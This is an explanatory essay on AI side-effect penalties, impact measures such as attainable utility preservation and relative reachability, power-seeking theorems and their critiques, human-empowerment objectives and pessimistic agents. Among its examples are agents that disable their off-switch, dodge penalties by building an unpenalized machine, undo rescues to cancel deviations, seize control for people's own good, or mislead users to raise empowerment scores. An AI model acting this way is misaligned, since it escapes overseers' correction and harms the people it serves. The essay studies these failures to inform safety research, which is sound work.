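A steward that may never finish learning what people value can still avoid destroying things they may turn out to want. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies this idea through a delayed specification game. An assistant can see the whole state of its world but doesn't know the true reward function, only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the possible ones. At some unknown later step, a person reveals the true function, and from then on the assistant maximises it. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about the function and can't affect when the person reveals it. It is in a similar position to a restaurant's cooks before the first customer orders, who prepare for a range of likely orders.

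### What to do until the goal is known

How well placed the assistant will be when it hears the goal depends on its POWER, a formal measure of how well an agent in state $s$ could pursue a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. For a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

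Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would get from $s$ onward if it knew $R$ was the true reward function and acted perfectly. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the assistant follows a policy $\pi$ until the person reveals the goal at step $t$. The paper proves that the expected value of doing so is

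$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar{R}(s_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\big]$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The best policy therefore trades the average reward it collects in the meantime against its POWER at the moment of revelation. If the person is likely to take a very long time, the POWER term shrinks towards zero, and the assistant can do no better than maximise the average.

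In the wetland example, holding back gives up some value now to keep POWER high. On a simpler scale than before, suppose a solar farm is worth 1 a year under hypothesis A and 0 under B, while an untouched wetland is worth 0 under A and 1 under B. The steward gives A a 60% probability and uses a discount factor of 0.9 a year. If it builds, the expected value is 0.6 a year forever, because nobody can restore the wetland, and its POWER is 0.6. If it holds back, the expected value is only 0.4 a year until people tell it which hypothesis is true. After that it can choose the better option and get 1 every year, so its POWER is 1.

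Let $p$ be the chance each year that people reveal the answer. The formula then gives POWER a weight of

$$w = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} = \frac{0.9p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

and gives the average reward the remaining weight. Holding back is worth $0.4(1-w) + w$, which exceeds 0.6 when $w$ is above one third, and so when $p$ is above 1/18, or about 0.056. The steward should keep the wetland if it expects to wait less than about 18 years for an answer. At a 10% yearly chance, holding back is worth 0.68 a year, and at 2% it is worth 0.49. A more patient steward, with a discount factor of 0.99, should hold back for any chance above about 0.5%, which corresponds to an average wait of 200 years.

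A fixed chance of revelation also makes the problem much easier to compute. In general, it is extremely hard to find the best policy for an agent that can't see everything relevant to its decision. With a fixed $p$, however, the assistant can plan as if it already knew its reward function, using a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The reward it should assign to state $s$ is

$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\bar{V}(s)$$

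where $\bar{V}(s)$ is the average of $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ over the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The assistant's best action then depends only on the current state.

This approach relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the steward can't hurry, delay or influence the answer, which rules out all the ways of rigging a learning process. The second is that somebody can supply $\mathcal{D}$, which is hard for the same reasons that writing down the true reward function is hard. Most of the practical rules avoid this second problem by replacing $\mathcal{D}$ with a set of goals that requires no knowledge of human values.

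### Penalties for lost possibilities

An impact penalty is a deduction from an action's score for the future possibilities it removes or changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They contrast a robot that would break a vase to save a few steps with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A suitable $\beta$ outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large gain from the omelette, so nobody has to list the things the robot mustn't break.

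The simplest measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It ignores the size of irreversible damage, because any irreversible action already incurs the maximum penalty. A robot that had to break an egg would incur no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$, with 1 meaning at once and 0 meaning never. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

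$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

For example, three vases, each intact or broken, have eight possible arrangements. If travel time doesn't count, breaking one vase makes four of the eight unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking all three leaves only one reachable, for a penalty of 7/8. Each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so breaking ten vases out of a hundred already brings it to 99.9% of the maximum. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but it would make the penalty depend on value learning again.

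Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ alongside its task. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could still collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

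$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are two extra goals, and doing nothing would leave the agent able to collect 10 under each. An action that changes these amounts to 4 and 12 has a penalty of $(6+2)/20 = 0.4$, multiplied by $\lambda$. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because staying on improves the agent's prospects under nearly every goal, so it could otherwise avoid being switched off without a penalty.

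Turner and colleagues chose the extra reward functions at random. They argue that this works because being able to achieve one goal usually goes along with being able to achieve others. For example, paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals the designers never thought of.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar rule from the idea that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent receives a bonus for being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a state drawn uniformly from all possible goal states. Breaking a vase reduces the bonus because the agent can no longer put flowers in it. To a good approximation, this is the delayed specification game with a fixed $p$ and a $\mathcal{D}$ in which each goal is to reach one particular state.

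### What the agent should compare itself with

All these rules need a baseline, and a badly chosen one can make the agent behave worse than it would without a penalty. Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. An agent trying to keep every starting possibility open takes the dish off the belt. In the 2018 tests, 1 was the best score and 0 meant that the agent had taken the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with AUP or relative reachability scored 0 when they used the starting state as their baseline.

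Designers could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This causes a problem called offsetting. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that would carry it over the edge. Without the agent, the vase would break, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

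Stepwise inaction avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent incurs the penalty for the rescue only once. But it can miss effects that arrive later. An agent that drops a vase from a high building changes little when it lets go, and by the time the vase is about to land, it will break even if the agent does nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate the future after each option and compare the results.

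Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a case where even that fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is what happens by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommend comparing the agent with a world in which it has done nothing from the beginning. In their 2018 tests, however, this comparison was prone to offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are formally the same kind of act, since each returns the world to what it would have been without the agent. People approve of only the first because of what they value, and the penalty contains no information about those values.

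Interference is a problem for the delayed specification game as well as for the penalties. Suppose a pond will silt up permanently unless the steward keeps clearing it. The steward can let it silt up at any time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the basic future-task rule makes the steward keep clearing the pond unless a task that needs a silted pond is more than a hundred times as likely as one that needs a clear pond. Similarly, taking the sushi is the right move in a game where every future use of the dish is equally likely. Giving proper weight to the customer's wish to eat would change the answer, but that weighting would have to come from value learning.

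The 2020 paper filters the bonus by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. If the real agent would need $n$ steps to reach a goal and the reference agent $n'$, the bonus for that goal is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, so the real agent gains nothing from being able to reach it sooner than the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance, no policy earns a larger bonus than the default policy. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to take the customer's sushi. By the same reasoning, it gives a steward no reason to stop someone else from draining the wetland, unless the steward's task includes protecting it.

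"Doing nothing" may also be hard to define. A car whose driver does nothing on a winding road will crash, so compared with that outcome, spilling coffee on the seats would not count as harm. A steward that operates a region's pumps and sluices has the same problem on a much larger scale. If the region would flood without it, almost anything it does compares well with inaction.

### Experiments in small worlds

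Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Depending on the gridworld, the agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a worker. Reaching the goal, or rescuing the vase, earned 1 point. The harmful act lost the agent 2 points, but it couldn't see this penalty.

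| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with a perfect model of the world | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP without a model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
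| AUP, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, although random goals contain no information about crates. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used their baseline and penalized gains, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for AUP in particular.

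The 2020 tests counted interference with the sushi and, in four other worlds, harmful side effects per episode:

| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with filter, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
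| Future tasks, with filter, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for reversibility failed in the box world and both puzzles because the agent had to do something irreversible to finish, and after that the bonus gave it no reason to avoid further harm. The filtered future-task agent caused no harm wherever the exact calculation was possible. A neural network can approximate the calculation in larger worlds, but in the three-coin puzzle the agent using this approximation caused about one harmful effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

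Designers also have to choose how strong the penalty is. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues picked the strength that gave the best results on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. Nobody would have that score for a new task. In 2020, they used the highest strength that still let the agent finish its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

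*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tests more directly whether a penalty prepares an agent for a correction. Agents acted for ten steps in the crate and person worlds, and the experimenters then calculated how well each could do if someone revealed the true goal. On 1,000 random goals, they compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty. In the crate world, AUP scored higher on 78% of the goals, and its average gain over all of them was 15.6 points. In the person world, it scored higher on only 49%, with an average gain of 1.2 points and a median gain close to zero. The researchers couldn't explain the difference between the worlds. On the goal the designers had in mind, AUP was ahead by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the person world. On the opposite goal, it was behind by only 2 and 20 points. The penalty therefore gained far more on the intended goal than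 it lost on the opposite one, although the researchers who built these worlds already knew which harm the agent should avoid.

### SafeLife

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside a tiny world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, presents a harder test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to simple rules that can produce complicated patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that a program can often solve a gridworld by filling in a table of values, but that this is impossible in SafeLife.

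*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks, using a single randomly generated reward function as the extra goal. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest amount of extra computation. Turner and colleagues called it surprising that one random goal was enough. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) counts this as evidence that the method works beyond gridworlds without sacrificing the task. The agents still caused some side effects, however, so a steward using AUP might protect most things and still lose the wetland.

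### Pausing before the step that destroys options

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* moves the penalty out of the reward function, so that an agent can start a plan and pause before an irreversible step. The agent works out the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from the task reward alone, and subtracts the impact only when it chooses its next action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)\,\big], \qquad \text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\max(Q_R(s,\varnothing) - Q_R(s,a),\,0)\big]$$

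The impact of an action is the average loss it causes over the reward functions that the agent still considers possible. Unlike attainable utility preservation (AUP), this measure doesn't include gains.

For example, suppose a cooking robot thinks it equally likely that someone wants cake or toast, and the right one is worth 1. Both require dough. Baking the cake has an expected value of 0.5 and an impact of 0.5, because half the time the person wants toast and can no longer have it. Let the penalty weight $\lambda$ be 2, and ignore the small discount for delay. With the penalty inside the reward, baking the cake is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the robot has no reason to make dough. With the new rule, making dough has no impact and leads towards something worth 0.5, so the robot makes it. The robot then waits, because waiting is worth 0.5 and baking is worth −0.5. If the person says "toast",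 the impact of making toast drops to zero and the robot makes it.

The pause is useful only if somebody answers. The robot values waiting at 0.5 because it calculates as if it will bake at the next step, but then it makes the same comparison and waits again. The rule doesn't make the robot ask a question or notice that the dough is going stale, so the designers have to combine the rule with a method for seeking information.

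The rule also depends heavily on which reward functions the agent considers possible. The researchers tested it in a cooking gridworld, using seven ways to combine two conflicting reward functions into a distribution. In one test, one function strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both gave pasta a small reward. Pasta needs the flour itself, so making dough rules it out. With four of the seven methods, the agent gave enough probability to a preference for pasta that it kept the flour, and with the other three it used the flour up. The agent should make the dough if the designers trust the two functions where they agree, and leave the flour alone if they don't.

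### Agents that do nothing, and agents that get around the penalty

Wide uncertainty can leave the agent idle. In another cooking test, both reward functions favoured cake, but one method treated them as noisy measurements and gave about a 22% chance that cake was bad. The robot then baked nothing so that it could still avoid cake. Two other methods usually stopped at dough, as the researchers wanted, but sometimes made nothing because they had inferred a negative reward for dough. The steward faces the same problem on a larger scale. If it makes no assumptions about human rationality, its list of possible reward functions includes the opposite of every sensible one, and any action with lasting effects makes some of them harder to satisfy.

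AUP can also leave an agent idle if the penalty is too strong. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any extra goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore always $\lambda$. This made the net reward $1-\lambda$, so with $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

An agent can also get around a penalty without breaking any rule. The model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch test for this reason. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. The two options looked almost equally good, so the penalty was 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would have made the penalty 250. Comparing longer simulated futures fixes this only if the simulation covers the time when the harm occurs.

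The steward could exploit the same gap by delegating. Suppose it builds a second machine, with no penalty of its own, that will convert the wetland into a solar farm. Once that machine is running, the wetland will disappear whether or not the steward acts, so a stepwise comparison won't penalize any of the steward's later actions for the loss. Only switching the machine on can incur a penalty, and only if the simulation runs far enough ahead and correctly predicts what the machine will do. If a superintelligence builds many other systems, designers would have to check that forecast for each one.

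Designers also have to get a trained system to follow the rule. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* points out that a formula for the right trade-off between a task and future options doesn't provide a way to train an AI whose decisions follow it. A system rewarded according to the formula during training may learn to act on something else.

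## Why keeping options open resembles seeking power

A steward that keeps its options open preserves its own ability to act. In the delayed specification game, the best policy trades present reward against POWER, and leaving a wetland alone is only one way to raise POWER. Money, computers, control of the pumps and protection against shutdown would also raise it, because each would help the steward serve almost anything people might turn out to want. Researchers who worry about AI systems with bad goals expect those systems to seek the same things, because they are useful for almost any goal.

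### Means that serve almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would all want to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

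Omohundro and Bostrom predicted the behaviour of agents whose goals an observer doesn't know. A steward with provisional values doesn't fully know its own goals, so it can apply the same reasoning to itself.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room and stay in whichever of two corners it prefers. If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 when it is off, the average of one draw, and 2/3 when it is in the room, the average of the larger of two draws.

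These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn, and someone who expected the agent to like being off would get different ones. The theorem avoids this dependence by starting from any reward function and counting the ways to reassign its rewards to states. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to "off" and the two corners. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, entering the room is best in four of them and switching off is best in two.

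If a reward function gives "off" the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of one corner produces a function that favours the room. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour the room as favour switching off. The proof requires a symmetry in which, after some relabelling of states, the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Irregular chance events can break this symmetry. The requirement is easier to meet for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, because only the states or cycles where they can settle matter. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend not to end up in any particular final state, and shutdown is often a single final state.

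They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real reward functions are not arbitrary.

The action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. In an example from Turner, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average. If one action is worth 5 under each of three equally likely goals and another is worth 6, 6 and 0, the first has the higher average, but the second is better under two of the three goals. An agent that knew its goal would usually take the second action, while a steward that had to act before people revealed the goal would take the first. A steward with unfinished values may therefore have more reason to seek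 POWER than most agents that already know what they want.

No real system finds the best policy in a complicated world, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to set A can be turned into $n$ different settings that lead to set B, and no two A settings produce the same B setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, the paper considers five opening moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If an agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour "down".

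Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so will produce stronger tendencies of this kind. But their condition also covers a procedure that picks a final outcome at random. Such a procedure has no motive, yet it will usually land in the larger set, just as a die usually lands on something other than 1. Because the theorem only counts settings, predicting what a trained system will try to do requires more evidence.

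### What the theorems leave open

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* disputes Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only aim is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first.

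Gallow asks which choices would be rational for a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires. It argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because after abandoning the goal, the agent is no longer failing to serve a goal it has.

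Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument for catastrophe depends on how much power agents would pursue and how much they would harm others to get it. He could use the money from a bank robbery but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

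Thorstad's most direct challenge to the theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorems' way of counting, most reward functions then favour Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to neutralise them. But if a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

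The steward avoids this dilemma if its probabilities come from evidence about human values, since people don't care which sheep it counts. Some rules for keeping options open still face it, including the unfiltered bonus for future tasks. That bonus gives every state equal weight as a possible goal, so a large enough Dreamland would attract an agent that used the bonus.

Thorstad also argues that counting rearranged reward functions doesn't show which ones an agent is likely to have. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Most rearrangements of these numbers favour a crime, but that doesn't make the person lucky to be decent. Training likewise selects some values over others. This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as probabilities, but it doesn't establish that training will select good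 values. Thorstad reports that a language model, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused for the right reasons. A single answer like this is evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but Soares's question about the cancer example was whether an AI would act on that understanding.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of Bostrom's thesis in a more general model. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. Free information counts as power because an agent can always ignore what it learns, which is the idea behind Good's theorem.

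Gallow remarks that power can be defined in a way that makes its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies that agents would also give something up to get it. For example, suppose a steward must choose between the "off" state, which is worth 1/2, and trying to reach the room, which is worth 2/3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The steward should accept a risk of failure of up to 25%.

But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can have one of two abilities:

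| Ability | Average if only one outcome is bad | Average if only one outcome is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Here, good outcomes are worth 1 and bad outcomes are worth 0. An agent that likes every outcome but one wants to be able to prevent that one, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants to be able to bring it about. A steward therefore has to know something about what people value before it can tell which options are most worth keeping.

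The disagreement matters less when an agent could achieve nearly everything. Tarsney points out that almost absolute power is attractive to nearly any agent of the kind he models, unless the agent's prospects are already good or it would have to give up a lot to get that power. The theory predicts little in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power. It therefore predicts most about a superintelligent steward with no equals, although Tarsney leaves open whether such a system's goals would be anything like random.

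Provisional values can provide some protection against power-seeking. Suppose the steward could take over the region's water board. If it does, it will score 1 once people reveal what they want, unless they want to run the water themselves, in which case it will score 0. If it doesn't, it will score 0.8 either way. Taking over has the higher expected score only if the steward thinks there is less than a 20% chance that people want to run the water themselves. The protection disappears if the steward's list of hypotheses doesn't include self-government.

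### Influence held for people who will decide later

Keeping options open is dangerous mainly when the options belong to the wrong party. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't defer, one party's power can reduce another's, as when the steward has the final say over the river and the residents therefore don't.

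Paul Christiano proposes an AI that gathers influence on behalf of people, who decide later how to use it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he supposes that an AI with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument that people can then expect to keep about 99% of the future. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI.

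Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The assumption is that people with AI helpers can similarly copy whatever works for a hostile AI. If the hostile AI would buy land and build factories to make paperclips, the people's AI can do the same and let its owners choose what the factories make. To do this, it only needs to know that they want to stay in control of what it acquires, not what they value in the long run.

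The symmetry is imperfect, however, because an AI working for people can't always copy a hostile AI's strategy. A hostile AI can move into places where people can't live, or release a disease that doesn't affect it, while an AI working for people has to keep them alive and able to think clearly. Copying also fails if AI systems are better at some objectives, such as making money, than at others, such as helping people work out what they want. An AI that stops to let its owners understand each move will also be slower than a rival that doesn't.

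People can also lose their influence without losing their property. If a rival's AI persuades the residents to sign away the wetland, their steward has failed to protect their judgement, even though it preserved their resources. The steward could also persuade them to do this itself, since it advises them. The 99 groups may also have conflicting aims, and if they use their influence to fight each other, they can achieve less than a single owner with their combined share could.

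### Increasing human power directly

Another proposal is to make human power the AI's objective. One line of work uses empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about the state that results:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that one gives about the other. When each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A farmer who can grow any of eight crops has 3 bits of empowerment, and one who can grow only four has 2. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents behaved as adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it.

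*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. The method, Empower, needs only text that people have already written. From that text, it takes the longest continuation to which another language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%. The first three have a combined probability of 77%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 31%, so the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a limit on how much empowerment the programmer would get from writing the text by hand. The assistant takes over the routine parts without having to infer the programmer's goal.

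This rule suits text that a programmer can delete. But people may still want to make a predictable choice themselves. If a town council has renewed the wetland's protection every year for thirty years, a steward could forecast the vote with great confidence, but renewing the protection without asking would take away the council's power.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) is closer to the steward's situation. Its approach avoids learning people's actual goals, because goals change and can't be fully identified from observation. Instead, the AI uses a model of the world to estimate how well people could bring about any condition they might want, and favours actions that increase this ability over the long term. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations, with an objective that combines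 power fairly across people and over time. It criticises the older measure for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they achieve their goals, and for lacking a way to combine several people's power.

Combining people's power into one measure is hard even in a simple case. Suppose one farmer upstream can grow eight crops and another downstream can grow two, and diverting water would change this to twelve and one. The total number of crops rises from 10 to 13. But if we measure each farmer's choice in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of crops) and add them, the total falls from 3 + 1 = 4 to about 3.6 + 0, because the downstream farmer no longer has a choice. Adding bits still doesn't distinguish the original split of eight and two from an equal split of four each, since both total 4 bits. A rule that prefers the equal split has to give extra weight to people with little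 power, and somebody has to decide how much. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) addresses the underlying conflict, where helping one person reduces what someone else can do.

Measures of human power also depend on which differences between options count. If every option counts equally, a customer choosing among 1,024 paint shades has 10 bits of choice, while a town voting between two councils has 1 bit. Anyone who thinks the vote matters more has to tell the AI so, which requires the kind of value judgement this approach was meant to avoid.

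Preserving people's options can also be paternalistic, because people often want to use them up. In experiments where autopilots shared control with a human pilot, those that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment kept hovering while the pilot was trying to land. A steward with the same objective might obstruct residents who had thought carefully and wanted to flood the valley for good. If it defers to them, it lets them close off options that their children might have wanted. Favouring human power without always maximising it reduces the obstruction but doesn't settle whose options should count.

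An AI can also leave every option open while influencing which one people take. Empowerment measures what a person could bring about, regardless of who shaped that person's wishes. If an AI calculates empowerment from what people believe they can do, it can raise the score by falsely telling them that a useless lever works. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants have a real potential to disempower their users. It warns that training systems to satisfy users in the short term may encourage behaviour that weakens those users over time.

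An AI that wants people to be powerful still has a final goal, so Bostrom's argument applies to it too. To protect the residents' choices, the steward may want control of the river, the electricity grid and the police, and it may expect to manage them better than anyone else. Its objective discourages this only if its model treats the residents' loss of that control as a loss of human power and correctly predicts whether the steward would give control back when they asked.

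## Rules that assume the worst about unknown values

A steward that takes control of the river for the residents' own good trusts its forecast of what will follow. A more cautious steward would also consider how bad the result could be if the forecast were wrong. A pessimistic agent judges each policy by its worst result among the hypotheses it still takes seriously, and picks the policy whose worst result is best. (Writers on public policy call a similar rule maximin.)

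### How a pessimistic agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent of this kind for a world in which nobody can list every outcome it must avoid. Its hypotheses are world-models, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe, and for the reward between 0 and 1 that it will receive, after any series of actions. These world-models can represent uncertainty about values by assigning different rewards to the same outcome. For example, a solar farm may bring a high reward in one world-model and a low one in another.

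At every step, the agent updates the probabilities of its world-models and ranks them. It keeps models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds a set share β, such as 95%, and ignores the rest. For each policy, it works out the expected reward in every model it has kept and takes the lowest figure. It then chooses

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

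where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. Within each model the agent still averages over chance events, so it is pessimistic only about which model is true.

An agent like this seldom tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

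### The wetland again

In the wetland example, the steward gives hypothesis A (people want cheap power) 60% and hypothesis B (people treasure the wetland) 40%. If β is 95%, A's 60% isn't enough, so the steward must also consider B. Building scores −120 if B is true, while leaving the wetland alone scores 0 under either hypothesis. The steward therefore leaves it alone, although building has the higher average score.

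Each 80%-accurate survey that favours A multiplies the odds on A by four. After two such surveys, the steward gives A a 96% probability, B drops out of the set, and the steward builds.

| Share the steward must cover (β) | Surveys in a row favouring A before it builds | Its probability for B by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40% |
| 95% | 2 | 4% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 0.07% |
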